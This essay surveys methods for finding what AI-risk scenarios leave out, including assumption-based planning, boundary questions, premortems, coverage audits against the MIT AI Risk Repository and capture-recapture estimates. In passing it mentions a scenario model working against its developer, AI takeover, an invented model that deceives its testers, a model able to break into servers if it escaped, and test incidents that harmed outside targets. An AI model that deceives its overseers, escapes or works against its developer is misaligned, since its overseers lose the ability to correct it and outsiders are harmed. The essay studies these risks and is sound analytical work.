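| A model acts against its developer's wishes | Present | Agent-4 works against OpenBrain, and AI later takes over |
| Harm to outsiders during testing | Absent | Tests reveal dangers but don't cause any |
| A contractor as the weak point | Mentioned | Outside evaluators test a model, but only as people who discover its dangers |
| Uninvolved organisations as victims of an escaped model | Mentioned | The safety team finds that Agent-2 could break into other servers if it escaped |

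*AI 2027* deserves credit for describing loss of control in detail more than a year before the incidents, as does Carlsmith for expecting smaller accidents before any catastrophe. But both were mainly concerned with AI systems that seek power, whereas most of the models in Irregular's tests did roughly what their testers had asked, only against the wrong targets.

Company frameworks and laws partly anticipated these incidents in other ways. In Meta's threat scenario, an AI system breaks into a company's network, but the aim is to collect a ransom or steal trade secrets. Anthropic's May 2025 policy listed the people who might steal a model, but nobody needed to steal one in these incidents. California's SB 53 covers internal models and unsupervised cyberattacks, but no reported harm from these incidents comes close to its thresholds.

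Many frameworks have an "if-then" design, which rests on the assumption that the danger begins after the test. This probably made harm during testing harder to see. A company could have noticed the gap by searching for unfamiliar risks, but SaferAI found almost no commitment to do that in the frameworks it assessed.

Hindsight makes the gap look more obvious than it was. The developers knew that a model with hacking skills should not reach the internet, so they meant to isolate the tests, but they had not prepared well enough in case the isolation failed. Habryka's earlier criticism of Anthropic's reliance on other companies' data centres had also hinted that partner companies could be a weak point, though he was worried about theft.

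A threat scenario about failed isolation would have raised simple questions, such as who checks that the machines are offline before each run, who watches the traffic, and who warns an outside organisation if something gets through. Asking the first question might well have prevented the incidents at Irregular. It would probably have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI already had warning signs and failed to act on them, much as British officials failed to act on Exercise Alice.

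### Grading *AI 2027*

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared the part of the project's *AI 2027* scenario set in 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

Some predictions were much more accurate than others. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, and if each prediction counts equally, the overall average rises to 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo average by category instead, because they consider computing power less central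 to tracking progress.

In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which delays this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario sentence by sentence, and few forecasters grade themselves so openly. This is a demanding test of what the scenario contained, but developments it omitted could not lower the grade. One sentence predicts that the training which teaches a model to write code will also make it a good hacker. In early 2026 they judged that AI was already very good at helping human hackers, but that its ability to hack alone was unclear. After the summer's incidents, a grader would probably mark that sentence higher. The same incidents also showed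 that the scenario included no careless contractor and no harm during testing, but those omissions would not lower its grade.

Suppose a scenario makes 15 predictions about important developments and 12 come true, for a score of 80%. If ten other important developments took place that the scenario never mentioned, its score is still 80%, even though it foresaw only 12 of 22 developments, or 55%. Calculating the second figure requires a list of important developments made independently of the scenario, and the result will depend on who makes the list.

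Grading a scenario can sometimes reveal an omission indirectly. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the top American companies were within about two months of each other, not three to nine months apart, as in the scenario they graded. This error reflected the scenario's neglect of rival companies.

The way a scenario is graded can also reward leaving things out. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed scenario is valuable even if its exact course of events is unlikely. A writer who wanted a high grade could make a few safe predictions and skip everything doubtful. Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests partly on the same kind of scoring. *Introducing AI 2027* praises a scenario he wrote in 2021 for how much it got right. The misses it lists, such as a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen,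 are also things he had written down.

Some statements can't be graded. One reader of the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that, until something goes seriously wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned.

A list of omissions can also mislead, because a wrong number may distort a forecast more than a missing factor. Another reader quoted Scott Alexander's review of researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. Her model ignored how long developers would spend training each system, which Alexander considered a reasonable simplification at the time. The serious error was in her estimate of the yearly improvement in algorithms, which she put at 30% when it turned out to be about 200%. A check for omissions would have flagged the missing training time but not this larger error.

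## Finding omissions while a scenario is being built

Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* only after its first year had passed. Finding a missing actor is much more useful while the writers can still add it. Several methods help, most of them from military planning, engineering or management. They differ mainly in where they direct a team's attention, so a team that uses only one will probably find only one sort of omission.

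### The assumptions a plan rests on

In assumption-based planning, a team takes an existing plan and looks for the beliefs about the future that could wreck it. RAND, an American research institute, developed the method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planning for a single most likely future had become risky. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

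1. List the important assumptions behind the plan, including those that nobody wrote down.
2. Pick out the ones that a plausible event could overturn within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing.
4. Find shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In a later book with the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar uses the example of dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, reserving a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case your own breaks down is a hedge. He calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and the dangerous assumptions are those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

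An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but its plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the Army's concept for future battles depended on it.

That concept rested on 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. To find unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look at the choices in a plan and ask what would have to be true for each choice to be right. For example, the data centres that *AI 2040* would put in Canada and Mongolia make sense only if both countries agree. Planners can also show their list to an outsider and say that these are all the load-bearing assumptions they could think of. According to Dewar, people have found some of the most critical unstated assumptions this way.

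Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that planners can never know when their list of assumptions is complete. A belief that everyone in the room shares may never be listed, and someone may remove an awkward one for political reasons. The method also needs an existing plan. Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, calls the method's niche "relatively narrow". Scenario writers who want to use it must therefore first say what a reader who believed the scenario should do.

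### Ulrich's boundary questions

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist, starts with people. In *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), he argues that every plan draws a boundary around the facts and people that count, usually without saying so. His method, critical systems heuristics, consists of twelve questions that bring this boundary into view. In simplified form, they are:

| Subject | Questions |
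|---|---|
| Who benefits | Whose interests does the plan serve? What is its purpose? What counts as success? |
| Who decides | Who has the power to decide? Which resources do they control? Which conditions are beyond their control? |
| Whose expertise counts | Who counts as an expert? What knowledge do they contribute? Who or what is supposed to guarantee that the plan works? |
| Who is affected without a voice | Who speaks for affected people who take no part? How can those people challenge the planners? Whose view of the world prevails? |

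A team answers each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they ought to be, and lists the differences between the two sets of answers. It can do this with a rough draft. For example, if only engineers count as experts in a scenario about hospitals, and the team thinks nurses should count too, the team has found an omission.

The team can't learn from the questions whether an omission would change the outcome. People with different values will also disagree about the second set of answers, though Ulrich would consider the disagreement a reason to hold the discussion. None of the twelve questions is about technology, which is a more practical weakness for AI scenarios.

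### One company, two methods

An invented scenario shows how the two methods differ. In 2029 one company is 18 months ahead of its rivals and keeps its best model on its own servers. Hospitals, banks and power companies use the model every day. Government inspectors at the company discover that the model deceives its testers. They order the company to withdraw it, and the danger passes. The resulting plan is to put all of the government's inspectors in the leading company.

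A team using assumption-based planning would soon notice the assumption of an 18-month lead. The plan depends on this assumption, which is vulnerable because Lifland and Kokotajlo found the top American companies within about two months of each other. A suitable signpost would be a rival's model coming within six months of the leader's in independent tests. As a hedge, the government could get legal authority over the next two companies in advance. The team would also list the assumption that nobody copies the model, which would lead it to consider spies, disloyal employees and open-weight releases.

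Using Ulrich's questions, the team would first identify the hospitals, which lose a service they rely on and have no say in the decision. Asking who guarantees success would lead the team to the inspectors, who may hope to work for the company one day. Asking who decides would lead it to the head of government, who could use the inspectors to take control of the model, one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe.

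| Missing from the scenario | Assumption-based planning | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|
| A rival that catches up | Found | Possibly found, as a condition beyond the government's control |
| Someone who steals or publishes the model | Found | Probably missed |
| Patients harmed by the sudden withdrawal | Probably missed, because the plan can succeed without them | Found |
| A leader who misuses the inspectors' power | Possibly found, but officials may prefer not to list it | Found |
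| A government that dares not withdraw the model because hospitals need it | Probably missed | Probably missed |
| Harm to outsiders during the inspectors' own tests | Probably missed | Probably missed |

Another team might fill in the table differently, but the last two rows show limits that would be hard to avoid. The fifth omission is the connection between the inspectors' power to stop the model and the hospitals' dependence on it. One method leads the team to the power and the other to the dependence, but neither prompts anyone to connect them. Whether a team finds the sixth omission depends on what it already knows. A team working today would probably list "our tests harm nobody" as an assumption, but few people would have thought to do so before the incidents of 2026.

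### Ten million combinations

Analysts can search for connections systematically with morphological analysis, the method behind the Centre for Future Generations' scenario set. They give each parameter a few possible values, discard inconsistent combinations and group the rest into scenarios. If the team in the invented example had included both "hospitals depend on the model" and "the government can withdraw it", it would have had to check whether they were compatible.

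The number of combinations grows very quickly. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of ten parameters with five values each:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

An analyst who spent one minute on each combination, without breaks, would need more than 18 years, and adding an eleventh parameter with five possible values would make the work take five times as long.

A team can reduce the number of judgements by assessing pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 judgements. A team can do that in a few days. Ruling out a pair of values removes all 390,625 (5⁸) combinations that contain it, even if the pair was ruled out by mistake.

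The Centre for Future Generations ruled out some pairs and triplets of values for its nine yes-or-no parameters. It excluded an arms race between the United States and China if AI cannot automate AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the gains from automation. It also decided that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be at least a year ahead of everyone else while the American lead over China was less than a year. The first rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations and the second removes 64. Some combinations break both rules, so together they remove 176, or about a third.

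Both rules may exclude important scenarios. The first may exclude an arms race that governments start because they wrongly expect AI to automate research soon. Jedlička's point that people act on their beliefs about a technology also applies to heads of government. The second rule makes sense if the leading developer is American, but read literally, it also excludes scenarios in which a Chinese developer is clearly ahead, because the American lead over China would then be less than a year.

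Analysts can also examine one parameter at a time. According to Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, Hua and Belfield did this in a study of EU competition law because their parameters allowed 486 combinations. This saves a lot of work, but analysts who do it give up the search for connections between parameters.

Another option is to ask experts which parameter values they expect and build scenarios around their answers. Kilian and colleagues began with 14 parameters, which gave 15,116,544 possible combinations of values. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that best represented clusters of the experts' forecasts. As Convergence Analysis points out, these scenarios can be only as accurate as the forecasts. A combination that hardly any expert expects will be left out, even though it may be one that someone looking for omissions needs to see.

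None of these reductions can add a parameter that nobody listed. Morphological analysis is good at finding neglected combinations of familiar things, but the team needs another method to find unfamiliar things.

### Starting from failure

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem, which takes less than an afternoon. A team leader describes the team's plan, then announces that it has failed disastrously. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the team uses the list to improve the plan. Because failure is the premise, people can mention a weakness without seeming disloyal.

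In the invented scenario, the team would imagine that it is 2030 and the inspections have ended in catastrophe. Someone might write that the inspectors' own test caused it. There is no guarantee that anyone will think of this, but the team would be looking for causes of any kind, including ones that fit no category on a list.

The evidence that people find more causes by imagining that an event has already happened is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein wrote that this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, citing *Back to the Future*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They found that people gave more reasons for an event when told it was certain to have happened. The certainty of the outcome made the difference, while placing the event in the past made little difference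 by itself. They also measured how many reasons people gave, which doesn't show that the reasons were correct.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan, such as listing its pros and cons. Their participants reviewed a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and the premortem reduced their confidence in it the most. This is useful if planners are too confident, as they often are. But lower confidence doesn't show that the participants found the causes that mattered. The research on support theory also suggests that naming more causes can make a failure seem more likely than it is.

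### Methods for AI developers

In 2023, AI companies had few established procedures for assessing catastrophic risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories and selected ten that might help. Three of them are for identifying risks. In scenario analysis, people reason forward from the present to possible harms. In the fishbone method, they start with a harm and repeatedly ask how it could have come about. A risk taxonomy is an organised list of risk types that people can go through to see what they have forgotten.

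Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies and the Delphi technique, in which experts give their forecasts separately before someone collates them. They deliberately reviewed only existing general techniques and warned that these would be "by no means sufficient" for catastrophic AI risks.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method that nuclear engineers use. They object that developers often test for certain well-known dangers without documenting why they chose them. Their assessment instead starts with the AI system and a taxonomy of its "aspects", such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, and what its surroundings allow it to do.

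For each aspect, the assessors consider how harm could come from the system's competence and from its incompetence. For example, a model's knowledge of medicines might help a poisoner, and gaps in that knowledge might lead it to tell a nurse to give the wrong dose. Considering incompetence fills a gap in companies' "if-then" frameworks, which require stricter safeguards only when a model is more capable.

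The assessors then trace the paths from each aspect to possible harm in society, working forwards and backwards. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The records are useful even if the estimates are poor, because a later reader can see which paths the assessors considered.

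Assessors cannot calculate these numbers as they would for a reactor, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in new ways. Wisakanto and colleagues say that no current method can completely guarantee safety. Starting with one system also makes some omissions more likely. Assessors are supposed to trace harm through society, but a danger that arises from a race between several companies is not an aspect of any one company's model.

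### Stories for insurers

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent search for unfamiliar catastrophes. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely on past events tend to assume that nothing worse can happen. Each story about a new catastrophe moves it out of the unimagined group, where nobody can estimate its risk.

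Carpenter and colleagues base their approach on an American programme for terrorism insurance. It asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta and the wind carried radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres across the city. Nothing like this had happened, but the details allowed insurers to work out which buildings and workers would be affected. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues describe a scenario in which a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars.

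An agency would write such a story and send it to insurance underwriters, who would estimate how often the event might happen and how much damage it would do. Meanwhile, the underwriters would update their estimates for real events. The agency would combine the figures, publish them with the story, and start on the next one. The writers and underwriters should be independent of each other.

The benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. If λ is the number of such events per year and ξ is the average damage from each, the expected annual loss is λξ. Suppose that an analyst who does not speculate would notice the danger anyway with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate is too low by:

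(1 − π)λξ

A hypothetical catastrophe that happens once in 50 years and costs $100 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing the risk would underestimate that loss by $1.5 billion a year on average.

This assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out. If they tend to exaggerate vivid dangers, more stories could make the total less accurate. Carpenter and colleagues expect a structured narrative to restrain exaggerated fears, since underwriters can examine its steps. But in Tversky and Kahneman's 1982 experiment, professional forecasters gave the more detailed story the higher probability. So an agency should probably also have some underwriters judge a bare version of each story, then compare the answers.

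Carpenter and colleagues intentionally model only sudden losses, so the agency would miss a gradual loss of human influence no matter how many stories it wrote. They also assume that nobody forgets an imagined event, but British officials imagined a large coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice and then failed to follow up on it. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and underestimate what they have still not imagined.

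### Stories by the people affected

Underwriters, engineers and AI researchers may overlook harms they would never experience themselves. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) therefore ask a wider range of people, including ordinary users and members of marginalised groups, to write scenarios. Their approach is partly a response to European rules that leave much of the search for "reasonably foreseeable" risks to technology companies, which may prefer to find risks that are cheap to fix.

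Participants first learn what the technology can do, where it fails, how it is developing, and what makes a good story. Each then writes a story about the technology's future effects and reflects on it, for example by explaining the values behind it or suggesting how to prevent the harm it describes. Researchers sort the effects in the stories into themes and can compare what different groups mention. This produces a list of possible harms and the stories that illustrate them.

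In the one-company example, a nurse might describe a night when the model became unavailable on a ward that no longer had enough staff to work without it. Engineers could think of this too, but they would probably know less about what would go wrong first. But a nurse is unlikely to know how a spy would copy the model. Kieslich and colleagues offer their method as an addition to existing assessments.

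Researchers who collect stories from participants may have to pay hundreds of people and read everything they write. The method can still leave out groups that are unable or unwilling to take part. The instructions also influence what people write. If the introduction describes only chatbots, few participants will write about drones. The number of stories that mention a harm reflects how readily people think of it, which may have little to do with how likely it is.

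### How well the methods work

Little comparative testing exists to help a team choose among these methods, and their developers mostly offer arguments and their own experience. Dewar says that assumption-based planning typically reveals at least one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In late 2000, for example, his team noticed that a manufacturer's plans relied on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had properly done so.

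This shows that the method can uncover a real omission, but not that another method would have missed it. An economist might have asked the same question without using the method. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nobody could prove the value of a planning method in the short term, and that following one plan over time would not prove it either unless there was a competing plan to compare it with. They judged the method by whether planners found it useful.

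Koessler and Schuett consulted an international standard and the literature, then chose their ten techniques using criteria such as whether a technique can handle rare but severe events. This is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't show which technique finds the most. They advise companies to use several.

A direct test would require fairly few resources. Researchers could take a detailed scenario, remove ten elements that affect its outcome, and give the shortened version to teams unfamiliar with the original. Some teams would use one of the methods, and others would spend the same time discussing the draft freely. The researchers could then count how many of the ten elements each team recovered and how many irrelevant items it added. The free discussion is essential because any method may look effective compared with not searching at all. But the test would measure only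 how well people find omissions that the researchers already know about.

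## Auditing a finished scenario

In a coverage audit, someone compares a finished scenario with a list that other people compiled. The auditor therefore has to consider items that may never have occurred to the writers, whereas a premortem or planning workshop can turn up only what its participants think of. Stelling and colleagues used a method similar to a coverage audit to check company safety frameworks. An auditor doesn't need the writers' cooperation and can use the same steps to check a scenario set or a law.

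### The steps of a coverage audit

1. Fix the text. Decide which version to audit and whether footnotes, supplements and blog posts count.
2. Choose a list by people who did not write the scenario, and choose it before looking for gaps. An auditor who compiles the list afterwards will tend to include whatever already seems to be missing.
3. Code the text. Go through it passage by passage and note which items on the list each passage concerns.
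4. Separate mention from causal role. Mark an item as present if it affects the course of events, mentioned if it appears but changes nothing, and absent if it does not appear.
5. Record any reason the authors give for leaving an item out or playing it down, and where they give it.
6. Have a second person code the text without seeing the first person's results.
7. For each item that is absent or only mentioned, work out whether a larger role would change the outcome or a decision based on the scenario.

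The auditor can test whether an item plays a causal role by imagining deleting every passage about it. If a later event would no longer have a cause, the item is present.

The second coder matters because people can agree by luck. Most items on a long list will be absent from any one story, so two careless coders who mark nearly everything as absent will agree most of the time. Suppose two people code 24 items as either absent or not, each marks 18 as absent, and they agree on 20 items, or 83%. Chance alone would make them agree on 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

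κ = (0.833 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The coders' kappa of 0.56 shows only moderate agreement, so they should settle the four disputed items before reporting what the scenario omits.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository as the list

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. The team copied each risk as it appeared in its source, so the same danger can appear many times under different names. For an audit, the team's 24 categories of risk are more practical than the individual entries.

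The table shows how many of the documents discuss some of these categories.

| Category of risk | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 56% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% |
| Concentration of power | 41% |
| Loss of human agency | 34% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as races between developers | 21% |
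| Interactions among many AI systems | 7% |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 3% |

The median document covers 8 of the 24 categories, and the highest count is 20, so an auditor who used a single document as a checklist would probably miss most of them.

The invented scenario about government inspectors, who order the leading company to withdraw a deceptive model, shows what such an audit can add.

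| Category | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | Present | The deception leads to the withdrawal |
| Overreliance on AI | Mentioned | Hospitals use the model, but nothing follows from this |
| Competitive dynamics | Mentioned | Rivals exist but do nothing |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Absent | Nobody misuses the model |
| Interactions among many AI systems | Absent | Only one system matters |

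Items that are only mentioned deserve particular attention, because the writers knew about them but did not develop them. For example, following up the hospitals' reliance would lead an auditor to the government that dares not withdraw the model. Assumption-based planning and Ulrich's boundary questions would probably both miss that government. The audit also shows where coders might disagree. One might classify the deception as AI pursuing its own goals, and another as a dangerous capability, since the repository includes deception in its definition of dangerous capabilities.

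Slattery and colleagues also sort the risks by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. Of the risks they could sort this way, only 13% arise before release, 62% arise after it, and the rest span both stages or have no clear timing. An auditor who checked the inspection scenario for harm before release would find none, and might then consider how the inspectors' own tests could harm outsiders.

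The method also works on a much larger scale. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that compared more than 1,000 governance documents with lists of risks, actors, industries and stages of development.

### Who is exposed

An auditor also needs to know whom the risks affect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 categories. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and the experts could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons.

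Experts rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 for vulnerability, meaning how exposed an actor is to a risk and how badly it would suffer. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI's decisions, had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically had medians of 3 or 4, and infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data, had a median of 2 for most risks.

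The experts' ratings of who is responsible for dealing with the risks were very different. Developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies got the highest ratings, usually 4 or 5, while affected stakeholders mostly got 2 or 3. *AI 2027* concentrates on much the same responsible actors, and the people most exposed to the risks make few of its important decisions. This may be accurate, since one expert argued that these people have neither the agency nor the leverage to reduce the risks. But an auditor should record separately who suffers a harm and who can change the outcome, because a scenario may cover one group well and neglect the other.

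None of the seven actor types in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is meant for attackers, which is a large gap. The paper defines an AI user as someone who uses or relies on a system "without significant modification", so a criminal gang that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model is not one. Anthropic's 2025 list of people who might steal a model would be a better guide to hostile actors.

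Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The types of actor and the scale of harm concerned people and institutions, so AI systems and animals could not count as victims. The team therefore left the AI welfare ratings out of its main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgement that the subject is unimportant.

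### What the repository leaves out

The MIT AI Risk Repository was incomplete when it started in August 2024. It had about 770 entries from 43 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025) and 23 categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Updates*, 2024). The team later added a category for interactions among many AI systems.

Some gaps in the database result from its selection rules. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents in languages other than English and those about a single industry, place or type of risk. One person sorted each entry, with team discussion where needed, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks in the same way. The database also does not record how risks affect one another. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would probably fall under several categories, and an auditor could tick all of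 them without noticing that the scenario leaves out how they are connected.

A more basic problem is that the list covers only risks. None of the 24 categories concerns open-weight models, so an auditor who relied on them alone could miss the gap Dickson found in *AI 2027*. The categories also leave out the Dutch government and any other country that could obstruct the deal in *AI 2040*. They include no defences, so a critic who fills only the gaps the list reveals will tend to raise the estimated risk. An audit therefore needs separate lists of technologies, actors and defences.

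### Estimating what nobody listed

Two statistical methods give a rough idea of how much remains unlisted. One is capture–recapture, which biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose that two teams independently list pathways to an AI catastrophe. The first lists 30, the second lists 24, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 pathways, or 40%. If it found the same share of all pathways, its 24 are 40% of the total:

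30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different pathways, so about 18 are missing.

Even if the assumptions hold, the estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A standard 95% interval runs from about 42 to 75, so the teams may have found nearly everything or little more than half. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same pathway. A stricter reader who accepted only 10 matches would estimate a total of 72, while a more generous one who accepted 15 would estimate 48.

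The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike. Suppose there are 60 pathways, but 20 are so unfamiliar that neither team would think of them. The teams draw their 30 and 24 from the other 40, and on average they share 18. The formula then gives a total of 40. The teams have found 36 pathways, so they believe 4 are missing when 24 are. Two groups of AI researchers who read the same forums could easily make this mistake. Pairing a group of researchers with a group of nurses, bankers or police officers would give a better estimate. If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate will be too high, because they will share few pathways even if few are missing.

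Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the items that have come up only once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If a dozen teams mention pathways 150 times in all, and 18 pathways are mentioned only once, then removing one mention at random has an 18/150, or 12%, chance of removing its pathway from the list. The next mention therefore has roughly a 12% chance of naming a new pathway.

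That figure is a share of future mentions, so it doesn't measure how many pathways are missing or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely the list is divided. All of the repository's 24 categories appear in at least two documents, so the formula would put the chance of a new category at zero. But Slattery and colleagues had adjusted the categories until they covered the risks already collected, so that zero is almost no evidence that the list is complete.

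No published study appears to have applied either method to AI scenarios. Capture–recapture would be easy to try because it needs only two teams and someone to match their lists. A large estimate of what both teams missed is a reason to keep searching, but a small one may only mean that the teams had similar ideas.

A search can also seem finished too early. Slattery and colleagues used software to rank thousands of papers by likely relevance. Their two screeners had gone through 50 irrelevant papers in a row, a common sign that it is time to stop, but only three of the four key papers they were using as a test had appeared. The fourth was several thousand places further down. A different ranking model brought it up within the first two papers. Auditors can run a similar test by checking whether their method finds a few omissions they already know about.

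### What climate scenarios had in common

Even a large set of scenarios can share an assumption. Climate researchers use hundreds of computer-generated scenarios to study how the world might limit warming. In 2021 Lorenz Keyßer and Manfred Lenzen pointed out that the scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5 °C reported by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assumed continued economic growth. Modellers had neglected futures in which strict climate policy shrinks economic output.

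This omission affected the conclusions. Because the scenarios assumed economic growth, they relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air and on extremely rapid technological change. Keyßer and Lenzen explored shrinking economies with a simple model and found that they would rely much less on either. They acknowledged that such a policy would face serious political obstacles. Modellers may have had good reason to think it unlikely, but because they left it out, readers could not compare its difficulties with those of the included scenarios.

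Slow growth also made projections inaccurate. Matthew Burgess and colleagues found in 2021 that emissions had fallen short of standard baseline projections largely because income per person had grown more slowly than the modellers assumed.

An auditor should review each scenario individually, then compare the whole set to find which values of each parameter never occur. Several AI scenarios might differ over who wins a race but all assume that investment keeps rising or that no government nationalises a developer. The Centre for Future Generations avoids the first assumption by including its Plateau scenario. Having many scenarios doesn't protect against such omissions if their authors started from the same model or read one another's drafts.

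### Quicker checks

A full audit takes days, but three lighter methods can cover part of it. The quickest is to count terms, as Dickson did with "open source". A count takes minutes and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't show whether a term is treated as a cause or only mentioned in passing. It also fails when people use words differently. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that the government doesn't watch its citizens. A high count therefore proves very little, though a low one is a reason to read the text more closely.

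A counter-scenario can show whether an omission matters, which a count or list of omissions cannot. It works best if the critic changes one assumption and keeps the rest. Someone who adds open-weight models to *AI 2027* and also slows down AI progress will not know which change altered the ending. If the ending stays the same, there was some justification for leaving the item out. But the critic still decides what happens after the change, so a fair test would also have a supporter of the original write a version with the same addition.

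Authors can also publish a statement of what they left out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Its short "Omitted risks" section names two exclusions: the danger that AI will help people develop new weapons or other hazardous technologies, and a future in which humans survive but do not flourish.

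They give two reasons for leaving out the disappointing futures. They want to avoid a debate about what counts as one, and they think few readers would expect to find them under the heading "existential". They give no reason for leaving out hazardous technologies, though they say that related principles of oversight could help. A reader therefore can't tell whether they thought this danger was small, too hard to address with technical research, or better left to others. The danger is now one of the main concerns of company safety frameworks.

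Even so, two paragraphs direct the reader elsewhere. Critch and Krueger also say in their preface that omitting other safety and social issues is not a judgement of their importance, and they call their list of hazardous social conditions incomplete.

A more useful statement would also give the direction of the error and what would change the authors' minds. For *AI 2027*, it might have read: "We leave out open-weight models because we expect them to stay at least a year behind. Including them would probably raise the risk of misuse. We would reconsider if the lag fell below six months." Such a statement can't include omissions the authors never noticed, so an outside audit is still needed alongside it.

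### What a long list costs

A checklist treats every item equally, so it doesn't show whether a scenario that covers 16 of 24 categories left out the eight least important or the eight most important. How often other authors discuss a risk is a poor guide to its importance. Competitive dynamics appear in only 21% of the repository's documents, but the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked them among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if no one took further precautions. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

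Expert ratings are only a partial remedy. The top five risks had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, too close for their order to mean much. Experts on a danger also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with strong forecasting records do. The figures also depend on the defences assumed. For dangerous capabilities, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

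Combining 24 risks with seven types of actor and 14 industries gives 2,352 cases. An auditor who spent two minutes on each would need about 78 hours, and a story that gave each case a role would be unreadable.

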